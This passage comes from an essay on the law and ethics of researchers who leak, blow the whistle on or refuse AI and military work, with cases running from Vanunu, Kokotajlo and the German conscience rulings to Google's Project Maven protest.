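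Sagar's doubts about a single leaker apply more strongly when many people share the secret. Under the unilateralist's curse, which also applied to Hall, the most alarmed person decides for everyone. If 100 people judge independently, each would have to be wrong less than about once in 2,000 times to keep the chance of a mistaken leak below 5%, and hardly anyone judges politics that well.

A possible leaker should therefore ask why her colleagues have kept quiet. Suppose 50 of them know what she knows, and she thinks disclosure is as likely to be right as wrong. None would disclose if it were wrong, but each would have some chance of having done so already if it were right.

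| Each colleague's chance of having spoken, if disclosure is right | Chance that all 50 stay silent | Her new estimate that disclosure is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (prison is likely) | 61% | 38% |
| 10% (speaking is fairly safe) | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Silence is very strong evidence when people could safely have spoken. Workers at Dimona had good reason to be afraid, so their silence was weak evidence. Vanunu could discount much of it, but not all, because many of them probably thought that Israel needed the bomb.

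The same arithmetic helps Rotblat's scheme. If 20 people know of a hidden bomb and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 88%. A mistaken report to an inspector does little damage, because the inspector can check it and drop it, whereas nobody can withdraw a newspaper story. So a researcher can report to a confidential authority on weaker evidence than she would need to go to the press.

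Even a justified leak may be more than anyone can demand. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that whistleblowers' dismissals and prison terms make one hesitate to call whistleblowing obligatory. Vanunu served eighteen years in prison for a disclosure that was unlikely to disarm anyone, which is more than any reasonable duty requires.

### Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter

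Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as its systems approached human ability. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking nearly $2 million, which he estimated was about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported the terms that May, OpenAI dropped them and he kept the equity.

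He had risked the money for the freedom to criticise the company, but he did not publish its secrets, and this limited what his warning could achieve. He could tell the public that he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but giving outsiders the kind of evidence De George asks for would have required documents that he still had to keep confidential.

On 4 June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to:

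- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop punishing critics through their equity;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

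The last request is the most contentious because the letter did not specify who decides whether a channel has failed. An employee may think the channel failed when the board read her report carefully and disagreed. An independent body would help, since its refusal to act would give her evidence about the merits of her concern that her employer's refusal would not. Thirteen people who compare their reasons before they speak are also less subject to the unilateralist's curse than one person acting alone.

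### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect an employee who reasonably believes that her employer is breaking the law. The signatories objected that many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Suppose a test suggests that an unreleased model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and managers decide to release it anyway. If no statute forbids the release, an engineer who reports it has no violation to name, and her employer can dismiss her for breach of confidence. Vanunu had no violation of Israeli law to name either, because it did not forbid the arsenal he objected to.

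Legislators can close the gap by protecting reports of danger as well as reports of crime. American law has done this for most federal employees since 1978, when Congress protected disclosures of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". But experts disagree about the gravest AI risks, and a company can call almost any worry speculative. A law can allow for honest mistakes by protecting any employee who had reasonable grounds for concern, and by directing her report to an official who keeps it confidential.

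| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company |
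| EU whistleblower directive of 2019 | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of listed EU laws, or acts that defeat their purpose | The employer or an authority; the public in limited cases |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law, security flaws that could let others steal AI technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, the attorney general, Congress, the employer |

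SB 53 protects disclosures about danger as well as illegality, but only for a few people. Earlier drafts included contractors and unpaid advisers. Under the final text, an engineer who maintains the computing cluster and finds an alarming result may have no protection, because assessing risk is not her job. California's general whistleblower law still covers her if she reports a crime. The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". It therefore gives little protection to a researcher who objects to a lawful military use of her model.

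The European directive protects more people, but only when they report breaches of law. From August 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to address some dangers becomes a breach that employees can report. An employee can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent. But the AI Act does not apply to systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

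Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would give a dismissed worker her job back with double back pay and stop employers from using contracts to remove her rights. The bill was still pending in early November 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027. None of these measures gives an employee a general right to decline the work.

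### When the work is classified

A security clearance changes which of these routes a researcher can use. California's attorney general has no general authority to receive classified information, so a report that SB 53 protects on an ordinary project may be a crime on a secret one. She can still go to an inspector general, an official who investigates a department from within. For intelligence work, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out the steps:

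1. The employee or contractor reports an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a false statement to Congress, to the inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report is credible.
3. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees.

Employees of ordinary Pentagon contractors have broader protection against reprisals, including for reporting substantial and specific dangers, but Congress excluded most intelligence contracts from that law. Delmas wrote in 2015 that intelligence contractors had no protection at all, and Congress gave them some in 2018.

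Formal protections for whistleblowers do not always work. Delmas describes how the FBI harassed four National Security Agency employees who had raised concerns through internal channels before Edward Snowden's leaks. Prosecutors charged one of them, Thomas Drake, who had also spoken to a newspaper reporter, under the Espionage Act. The case against him was reduced to a single misdemeanour in 2011.

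The Espionage Act punishes unauthorised disclosure of defence information with up to ten years in prison for each offence. It has no public-interest defence, so a leaker could meet every condition Delmas sets and still be guilty. When Daniel Ellsberg stood trial in 1973 for leaking the Pentagon Papers, his lawyer asked him why he had copied them, and the judge did not let him answer. The judge later dismissed the case for government misconduct, so no jury ever reached a verdict.

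Opponents of a public-interest defence argue that it would encourage every official who feels sure of herself to leak, an example of the unilateralist's curse, and that a trial would expose more secrets. But if juries accepted the defence only on strong evidence, a careless leaker would still face prison. Canada has a narrow public-interest defence, which normally requires the person to try official channels first.

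A clearance also limits what a researcher can say after she leaves. Kokotajlo could refuse to sign because OpenAI asked for his promise as he was leaving. Many people who handle the most sensitive secrets sign when they start, and must submit related writing for government review for the rest of their lives. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, hand over his earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim it contained classified information.

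## The legal right to refuse: a German case of 1989

Whistleblower laws do little for a researcher who wants to stop doing a piece of work without disclosing anything. German labour law helps her more than most countries' labour laws do. On 24 May 1989 the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht, or BAG), Germany's highest court for employment disputes, ruled on the case of company doctors who had refused to help develop a drug because soldiers might take it in a nuclear war.

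### The doctors and the drug

The doctors did research for a pharmaceutical company that was developing a drug to prevent vomiting, which radiotherapy and chemotherapy often cause in cancer patients. Heavy radiation from a nuclear explosion also causes vomiting, and a company paper mentioned that soldiers could use the drug in a nuclear war. The doctors feared that a drug that kept irradiated troops functioning would make such a war easier to contemplate. They refused to work on it, and the company dismissed them.

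The doctors' reasoning was open to argument, since an anti-vomiting drug is many steps removed from a nuclear war, and a refusal could have delayed a treatment that cancer patients needed. But the judges asked whether the conflict of conscience was genuine, not whether the doctors were right, and sent the case back to a lower court to establish more of the facts.

A later judgment of the same court, *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011), restates the German courts' definition of a decision of conscience. It is a serious moral decision, in terms of good and evil, that a person in a particular situation experiences as so binding that she could not act against it without serious distress. The employee must describe a concrete conflict and show that she treats the prohibition as absolute. If she does, the judges do not examine how good her reasons are, a rule they trace to the 1989 case.

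This is a much lower standard than De George set for whistleblowers, who need evidence that would convince an impartial observer. The difference makes sense because a mistaken disclosure can harm many people, while a mistaken refusal mostly inconveniences an employer who can give the work to someone else. But because the judges test only sincerity, an employee who wins in court has not shown that the work was wrong.

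### How conscience limits an employer's instructions

Article 4 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, protects freedom of conscience. Witschen points out in *Restriktive Auslegungen des Rechts auf Gewissensfreiheit* that the article lacks the usual clause letting ordinary statutes limit the right, and that courts nonetheless rarely applied it outside cases about military service.

The Basic Law mainly restrains the state, but the courts also apply it indirectly to private employers, such as drug companies, through the employer's power to give instructions. An employment contract usually describes a job in general terms, and the employer fills in the details by telling people what to do, where and when. German law requires the employer to use this power fairly, with regard to both sides' interests. The employee's constitutional rights help to determine what is fair, so an employer who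 knows of a serious conflict of conscience has to take it into account.

The Basic Law also protects the employer's freedom to run a business, so judges have to balance the two rights. The Munich labour court set out the 1989 test in *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026). Judges consider how severely the instruction intrudes on the employee's conscience and how likely this is to happen again. They take into account that she accepted some limits on her freedom when she signed the contract. The judges in the 1989 case also considered whether the company urgently needed these doctors on the project and whether it had to expect more refusals.

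If the balance favours the employee, the instruction does not bind her and refusing it is not a breach of contract. The BAG's *Versetzung* (2017) established that she does not have to obey an unfair instruction even provisionally, while she waits for a ruling. But if a court later finds the instruction fair, she has refused work that she owed.

### What the employee could have foreseen

In 1989 the court asked whether the doctors should have expected such a conflict when they took the job. People who join a drug company can hardly expect to do military research, but an engineer who joins a missile manufacturer can.

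The 2011 case made this question less important. A Muslim man had worked in a retailer's car wash and, after it closed, as a general helper in its department store. In February 2008 the store told him to go back to stocking the drinks section. He refused because his faith forbade him to help sell alcohol, and the store dismissed him. He had stocked alcohol before and could have guessed that a shop helper might be asked to do so. The judges still accepted his objection, because people's convictions can change and the law gives new convictions the same weight as old ones.

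They made an exception for someone who knew when she signed that her convictions would never let her do the agreed work. She normally cannot later refuse it on grounds of conscience, and a court may doubt that she is sincere. Most researchers at frontier laboratories are in a very different position. An engineer who joined to improve a chatbot, and whose employer later won a military contract, is more like the man from the car wash.

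An employee should give the real reason as soon as she refuses. She must follow the instruction until she reveals the conflict. A doctor in Munich who refused to carry out an examination in 1999 lost on appeal partly because he had cited a fear of bias at the time and had not mentioned a moral dilemma.

### Why the employer could still dismiss her

Kort (1990), in *Anmerkung zum Urteil des BAG vom 24.05.1989*, discussed the doctors' case under the headings of conscience and protection against dismissal. An employee can be entitled to refuse an instruction on grounds of conscience and still lack protection against dismissal. Her contract still covers all the work she promised, and her conscience prevents her from doing part of it, much as an illness might. If the employer has no other suitable work for her, it can dismiss her with notice for a personal reason that involves no misconduct.

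An employee dismissed for misconduct can have her unemployment benefit suspended for up to 12 weeks, which normally does not happen after a no-fault dismissal.

The outcome then depends on whether other work exists. *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* requires the employee to outline which tasks she could do and the employer to prove that it had nothing suitable. The employer normally has to offer her a vacant post that it needs to fill, but it need not move a colleague out of a job to make room. If she could have foreseen the conflict, it need only consider the obvious and easy alternatives. The lower court had not checked whether the man could have stocked bread or vegetables, so the case went back to it.

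The right is therefore most useful in a large organisation. A company with fifty research projects can move one doctor to another, but a small laboratory that trains one model for one military customer may have no other work for someone who refuses.

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought freedom of conscience exists mainly to spare people from having to act on their consciences, partly by supplying alternatives. Witschen objects that, on this view, the right protects the system from the individual, when it should protect the individual. Luhmann's view still describes the German rule fairly accurately, since the doctor moves to another project, a colleague takes her place, and the research that troubled her goes on.

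### A tram and a software project

The Munich case shows how weak the right can be when the work is far from any fighting. In August 2024 the city's transport company painted a tram in army camouflage, with a recruiting slogan. The state had recognised one of the company's drivers as a conscientious objector in 1993. In January 2025 he and two colleagues wrote to the management that they could not drive the tram. In May the company assigned it to him anyway. He radioed the dispatcher, who arranged a swap at the terminus, and the company later reprimanded him.

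In May 2026 the court found his conflict genuine but ruled that he had to drive the tram. The judges reasoned that a pacifist objects mainly to shooting people, and that the objection carries less weight the further the work is from that. He had also had to drive it only once in 21 months. Keeping him off it would have taken little effort, but the company would have had to make the same allowance for all of its roughly 5,000 employees, and others might have refused other advertisements.

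That last step is doubtful. Only three of about 650 tram drivers had objected, and the company could have excused all three and still had enough drivers for one tram. The driver's appeal is pending. If other courts accept the reasoning, an engineer who maintains a general model that the army also uses will have a weak claim, while one who adapts it to select targets will have a much stronger one. The engineer's work is also continuous, so a court could not reject her claim because the conflict was rare.

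A soldier had more success objecting to software work. In 2003 Florian Pfaff, a major in the German army, refused to continue with a military software project because he believed it might support the American-led invasion of Iraq, which he considered illegal. A military court demoted him, but in June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him, holding that the army should have offered him other work that his conscience allowed. The court took his doubts about the war's legality seriously even though he was not a pacifist and his software was only indirectly connected to combat.

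Companies cannot use this protection. A metal manufacturer objected in 1989 to paying wages to employees who were absent for abortions. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear its complaint. *Das Gewissen der Metallfabrikanten und die Abtreibung* (BVerfG, 1989) explains that the Basic Law gives legal persons, such as companies, no freedom of conscience. A German laboratory that objects to a military order therefore needs a different legal argument from the one its engineers can use.

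### Employment at will in the United States

Most American employers can dismiss a worker at any time for any reason the law does not forbid, a rule known as employment at will. Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical, tested the limits of this rule in a case similar to the German one. She objected to developing a liquid medicine for infants because it contained a large amount of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued.

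The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled against Pierce in 1980. The court held that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate a clear public policy, but that the employee must find that policy in a statute, a regulation, a court decision or, sometimes, a professional code. Neither her medical judgement nor the Hippocratic oath was enough. The judges feared chaos if any doctor's conscience could decide whether a project continued. That fear would be reasonable if Pierce had claimed a right to stop the research, but it is no reason to prevent a doctor from moving to other work, which is all that German law offers.

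The main exception is religious. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers with at least 15 workers to accommodate an employee's religious practice unless this would cause "undue hardship". Federal guidelines extend the protection to moral beliefs held with the strength of traditional religious views. For decades courts let employers refuse any accommodation that imposed more than a trivial burden. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), which concerned a Christian postal worker who refused to deliver parcels on Sundays, the Supreme Court required employers to show that the burden would be substantial in the context of their whole business. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would struggle to show that reassigning one engineer was such a burden.

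Political and strategic opinions do not qualify as grounds for refusing work. An engineer who believes it is always wrong to help kill people may have a claim, but one who thinks a particular contract will set off an arms race probably has none, even though her objection may be better informed.

Someone who leaves over a religious objection may at least receive unemployment pay. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, made sheet steel at a foundry in Indiana until his employer closed that department and moved him to one that made tank turrets. All the remaining departments made weapons parts, so he quit, and the state refused him benefits. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the US Supreme Court ruled for him, eight to one. Thomas had admitted that he could in good conscience produce raw steel that might end up in a tank, and a fellow Witness saw nothing wrong with making the turrets, but the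 majority held that courts should not second-guess where a believer draws the line.

Many AI researchers would recognise the line Thomas drew between making a general material and making the weapon. But the Court protected it only because it was religious, and stated that a personal philosophical choice would not have been enough. The judgment gave him money from the state but no right to keep his job.

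### Objecting to one particular war

Rotblat was willing to build a bomb against Hitler but not against anyone else. The law often treats such conditional objectors worse than people who reject all war.

In *Gillette v. United States* (1971) the Supreme Court considered the cases of two men who refused to fight in Vietnam. Guy Gillette would have fought to defend the United States, and Louis Negre, a Catholic, believed he had to distinguish just wars from unjust ones. Congress exempted only objectors to "war in any form", and the Court upheld that rule by eight votes to one. The majority thought objections to a single war were too varied, and too likely to change with events, for draft boards to judge them consistently.

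The case concerned conscription, so it does not govern what an employer may ask. But its reasoning creates a difficulty for a researcher whose justification for taking part is conditional. The more carefully she ties her participation to evidence, the more her refusal looks like a judgement about policy and not a fixed principle. British law contains a similar test, and a researcher who refuses because she has learned that the rival dropped out may fail it.

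This is a poor way to sort good objections from bad ones. A person who has thought about when a war is just takes her conscience no less seriously than someone who follows an absolute rule, though the absolute rule is easier for an official to recognise. The German definition, with its reference to "a particular situation", allows for her objection, as Pfaff's case showed, by letting courts test each person's sincerity. That is easier for a judge with one engineer than for a draft board with thousands of young men.

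### When the government orders a company to supply it

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its first section on priorities, now 50 U.S.C. 4511, lets the president require a company to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defence and to perform them before its other work. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. In 2026 officials threatened to use the act against Anthropic. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it, as Congress has done many times.

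How much the government could demand of an AI company under the act is open to dispute. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms of sale. A frontier laboratory could argue that it does not supply a model without safeguards, or that its usage policy is one of its terms. The government could reply that it wants the same model other customers get, and that terms of sale cover price and payment but do not let a supplier decide how the military uses what it buys.

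The power covers "contracts or orders (other than contracts of employment)". The president can therefore order a laboratory to supply a model but cannot use this section to order an engineer to work on it. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery and involuntary servitude, also limits forced labor. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in effect sent workers to prison for leaving a job after taking an advance on their wages.

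Engineers who act together have less protection. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, the president can ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days if it endangers national health or safety. But the act also forbids courts to make an individual work without her consent, so an engineer can still resign while a strike is suspended.

The company's managers could plead that the law left them no choice, which is a form of duress. An engineer can't use that excuse, because the order doesn't apply to her, though she may have excuses of her own, such as a visa that depends on the job. The order also doesn't protect her from dismissal if she stays at the company but refuses the work.

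Resignations could in theory defeat an order, because nobody can maintain a frontier model without skilled staff, but in practice a great many people would have to resign. If, for example, a company needs 20 people for the work and has 200 who could do it, the order fails only when 181 have left. The first 180 resignations may slow the work and show the public how many people object, but they do not stop it.

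Governments can also draft researchers into the military. During the Second World War the US Army drafted young scientists and technicians and sent many of them to Los Alamos as soldiers in its Special Engineer Detachment. Unlike Rotblat, they could not resign. President Roosevelt asked Congress in 1944 and 1945 for a law to let the government direct civilians to war work, but Congress did not pass one.

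### War as an exception

International law forbids forced labour but lets states compel some work in wartime. The International Labour Organization's Forced Labour Convention of 1930 defines forced labour as work demanded "under the menace of any penalty" from a person who has not volunteered. The definition excludes purely military work done as compulsory military service, and work that a state demands in an emergency such as a war, flood or epidemic.

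The emergency has to be real, and the demand should last no longer than the danger requires. A peacetime race for better AI does not qualify, even if a president compares it to the Manhattan Project. A second convention, from 1957, also forbids forced labour as a way of "mobilising and using labour for purposes of economic development". China ratified both conventions in 2022, and the United States has ratified only the second.

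Article 12a of Germany's Basic Law makes an unusually explicit exception for war. Once parliament has declared that the country is under attack, the state can assign men liable for military service to civilian jobs that supply the armed forces. If too few people volunteer, a law can also restrict workers' freedom to leave such jobs. A German engineer therefore has a stronger right than an American to refuse a task in peacetime, but could have a weaker right to resign in a war.

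### Britain

The Equality Act 2010 protects employees against discrimination over religious or philosophical belief. The leading test comes from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), in which an appeal tribunal accepted that a property company's head of sustainability could rely on his belief about climate change. To qualify, a belief must be genuine, weighty, coherent and worthy of respect in a democratic society. It must also be more than "an opinion or viewpoint based on the present state of information available".

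Pacifism qualifies as a protected belief, so a British laboratory may not dismiss someone for being a pacifist. If it dismisses her for refusing a military task under a rule that everyone must work on every contract, it has to show that the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, because the rule puts pacifists at a disadvantage. Employers have won such cases, including one brought by Lillian Ladele, a London registrar who refused on religious grounds to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples. She lost in the Court of Appeal in 2009 because the council had a legitimate aim of serving everyone equally. Pleasing a military customer is a weaker reason, but a court might still accept it if other staff could not easily take over the work.

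British courts cannot order an employee to do her job, so she can leave. But in 1940 Parliament allowed ministers to direct civilians to war work, and it could do so again. Employees can also bargain for more than the statute gives them, as the union at Google DeepMind was trying to do in 2026.

### China

Chinese labour law lets an employee resign with 30 days' written notice. It also lets her refuse work that a manager orders in breach of safety rules, but it gives her no comparable right to refuse on grounds of conscience. People who handle state secrets face a further period in which rules limit where they may work and whether they may leave the country.

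Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and assist the state's intelligence work in accordance with the law. Training a commercial model is not intelligence work, so the duty would arise only if an agency asked for, say, access to the model or help in adapting it. The law punishes people who obstruct the agencies, with up to 15 days' detention in minor cases. It does not make clear whether a polite refusal counts as obstruction, so few people would want to risk one.

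The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 goes further. Once the state orders a mobilisation, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 must perform defence service, which includes supporting military operations, unless they are in an exempt group such as pregnant women.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

The clearest international statement of a scientist's right to refuse is in the Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2017. Where projects undermine human welfare, dignity or rights, or have both civilian and military uses, the Recommendation gives researchers "the right to withdraw from those projects if their conscience so dictates", and a right and a responsibility to report their concerns. The 1974 version mentioned withdrawal only as a last resort.

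This text describes the German doctors' situation almost perfectly, since their drug had both kinds of use, and it also describes that of an engineer at a frontier laboratory. But as a recommendation, it does not bind the states that adopt it. They promise only to bring it to the attention of their authorities and report on what they have done. An employee can't sue under it, and it does not settle whether she keeps her salary after she withdraws. The United States has also given notice that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. The text is useful mainly as a model for those who can make binding rules, such as a university that writes a right of withdrawal into its contracts.

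The general position for a civilian researcher at a private company is as follows.

| Country | May she refuse a task? | Does she keep the job? | May she resign freely? | Can the state compel her to work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes, for a serious conflict of conscience, if the balance of interests favours her | Only if the employer has other suitable work | Yes, with notice; a law can restrict this if the country is under attack | Only in a defence emergency, mainly men liable for military service |
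| United States | Only for a religious or similar moral belief, or if the task breaks the law or a clear public policy | Usually, if one of those exceptions applies; otherwise the employer can dismiss her | Yes | Not under the Defense Production Act, which reaches the company; Congress could bring back the military draft |
| Britain | Sometimes, for a religious or philosophical belief | Yes, unless the employer can justify requiring the task | Yes, with notice | Not in peacetime; Parliament allowed it in 1940 |
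| China | No general right on grounds of conscience | No specific protection | Yes, with 30 days' notice; limits apply to people who hold state secrets | Yes, after a mobilisation order; she must also assist intelligence work |

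## Google and Project Maven, 2018

In 2018, thousands of Google's engineers protested against a Pentagon contract to supply AI to Project Maven, a programme to analyse video from drones. US law gave them almost no right to refuse military work, but after the protests Google decided not to renew the contract. Many people had helped to build the technology, and most had never expected the military to use it. Philosophers disagree about how much blame each of them would share for a wrongful strike.

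### What Maven did

The Pentagon launched Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. Five people might stare at a screen all day and still miss a lot, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron) reports that the Pentagon wanted software to find vehicles and other objects in the footage, in as many as 38 categories, and to track people as they came and went.

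Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the project from day to day, wanted Google more than any other company. He first tried its two AI research laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, but neither agreed. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and was looking for customers, did. Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Maven, gives this account in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Google signed an 18-month contract in September 2017. Cukor hoped to get the detection algorithms and a kind of Google Earth for war, on which an officer could click on a white dot, take its coordinates and aim at them.

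Maven's first algorithms reached American special forces in Somalia by the end of 2017. The algorithms processed each frame of video separately, so their labels flickered on and off, and the operators soon disconnected the algorithms. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human analysts had seen. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

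### The protest

Laura Nolan, an engineer in Dublin whose team ran part of Google's cloud infrastructure, learned of Maven by accident in late 2017. A colleague in San Francisco told her that her team would have to help build "air-gapped" data centres, which are disconnected from outside networks so they can process classified information. When she asked why Google needed anything so expensive, he mentioned Maven, she recalled in Internet Health Report (2022). Most staff learned of the project only in late February 2018, through an internal mailing list, and the news site Gizmodo published the story in March.

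Google said it was supplying TensorFlow, its free software library for building machine-learning systems, for use on unclassified data. It added that the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Gizmodo (2018) pointed out that the military could have carried on without Google if TensorFlow had been the company's whole contribution. But ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, which academics wrote to back the protest, said Google was also supplying engineering.

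The employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to cancel Maven and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that the military could easily use it to help with both. They also rejected the argument that Google's involvement was justified because Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work. "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," they wrote (IT-Online, 2018). By early April more than 3,100 people had signed, according to The New York Times. The total later passed 4,000, or about 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees of Google's parent company.

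Some employees went further than signing. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that nine engineers in the cloud division refused to build the air gap, and that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, said the company would postpone it. In May about a dozen people resigned. One told Gizmodo that leaving was "the strongest possible statement." Another said they had tried to remember that Google's decisions were not their own, but still felt responsible for raising the alarm.

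Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that on 1 June Greene told her staff Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. The petition, the boycott, the resignations and the press coverage all came within a few months, so it is hard to say which persuaded the company. In the version of Bloomberg's story that Gulf Times carried, sources called the nine engineers' boycott a catalyst for the rest. Those engineers had unusual leverage because Google needed the air gap to win larger contracts and, unlike the Chicago petitioners of 1945, they had not yet done the work. Maven was also a small contract that Google could afford to lose.

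### The 2018 principles and their reversal

In June 2018, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technology whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help others do so, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

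The principles did not clearly exclude another project like Maven. Google could argue that a program that finds people in a video is not a weapon, even if a drone crew uses it to choose whom to kill. Laura Nolan thought there were no accepted international norms on surveillance to violate. She also thought the weapon was only "the tip of the spear", with a great deal of surveillance and analysis behind it. She finally decided to leave because of the principles.

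Google's algorithms supported American operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon took on Maven work too. Cukor telephoned Palantir, a data-analysis company, about the map display, and over six months Palantir built a pilot of what became the Maven Smart System. In 2022 American officers used the system to send Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in a day. General Chris Donahue, who had overseen that work, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system. By 2026 every American combatant command had it, and US forces were using it against Iran, where they struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, though Manson cautions that this number is not necessarily due to AI.

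In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if the protest at Google had not delayed Maven. The strike did not use Maven. An Air Force review found that a child was visible in the footage two minutes before the launch, so a good detector might have led someone to call off the strike. But the crew's main error was mistaking an aid worker for a bomber, and software that labels people and vehicles would not have corrected that. The team member also assumed that Google would have built a more reliable detector by 2021 than Maven's other suppliers did.

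Google returned to military work gradually. By 2021 it wanted part of a new Pentagon cloud contract, and a defence official predicted that its leaders would be better prepared for staff protests this time, according to Fortune (2021). It won a share the following year. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promises on weapons and surveillance from its principles, as TechRadar reported. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika said there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. Google had therefore adopted much of the case for a national AI supremacy project. In 2026 it signed a contract for classified military work.

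The employees had asked for a policy that Google would "enforce", but the principles gave staff no legal right to hold the company to its promise, even if they had joined or stayed because of it. A researcher who relies on such a promise should ask who can change it and whether she would learn of a change in time to leave.

### From a software library to a strike

Suppose a programmer improves how TensorFlow handles images, and years later an American drone kills a bystander whom a Maven algorithm picked out. The strike is hypothetical, but the steps leading to it follow Maven's design.

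The programmer published her code for anyone to use. She could not have known about this strike, but she could have guessed that some army would use the library. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) argues that developers of civilian AI bear some responsibility for its reasonably foreseeable uses, and that use in conflict is foreseeable for almost every such system. Developers can reduce this responsibility by testing what a system could do in a conflict, hiding a mark in the model so that others can trace it, and monitoring and reporting military use.

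But if almost every AI developer can foresee military use, foresight alone can't distinguish the programmer from someone who trains a model to find targets. It also matters how specific the programmer's knowledge was, how many other people's decisions separated her work from the death, and what she was trying to do. By all three measures, she is barely involved. She wanted to improve a tool for everyone, and the military could have used a different library.

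Next, people label images to train a model. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had given some of this work for Maven to low-paid online workers, who apparently did not know its purpose. They were causally closer to the strike than the programmer was, but had less reason to suspect that their work would contribute to it. A person's distance from a harm is therefore a poor guide to what they know about it.

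A Google engineer who trains a detector on drone video knows who the customer is and what the software is for, even if nobody tells her where the drones fly. She intends the military to find things with it. She may hope that better detection will spare bystanders, which is a good motive, but it does not change what she is building. Google made a similar distinction in its 2018 principles, saying it would consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or developing custom solutions.

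Other engineers may build the data centre that runs the software. Before the conversation in San Francisco, Laura Nolan could have helped build one for Maven believing it was for banks, whereas afterwards she would have done the same work knowing its purpose.

In the field, the detector marks a person, an analyst confirms the detection, a commander orders the strike and a crew fires. Lawyers often treat a free and informed decision as breaking the chain of causation, so that whoever makes it is responsible for the result. Google relied on a similar idea when it stressed human review, but that idea only holds if reviewers actually assess the algorithm's conclusions. One officer told Manson that he approved them in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." When people review targets that quickly, the engineer who decided how many false alarms to tolerate may have more influence on who dies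 than the reviewer.

If the work is classified, an engineer may never learn that her work was used in a strike. In an April 2026 letter quoted by Quartz (2026), Google employees complained that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". An engineer who knows this in advance can't later excuse herself by saying nobody told her, so she has to decide whether to take part based on what the customer is likely to do.

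### Three theories of shared blame

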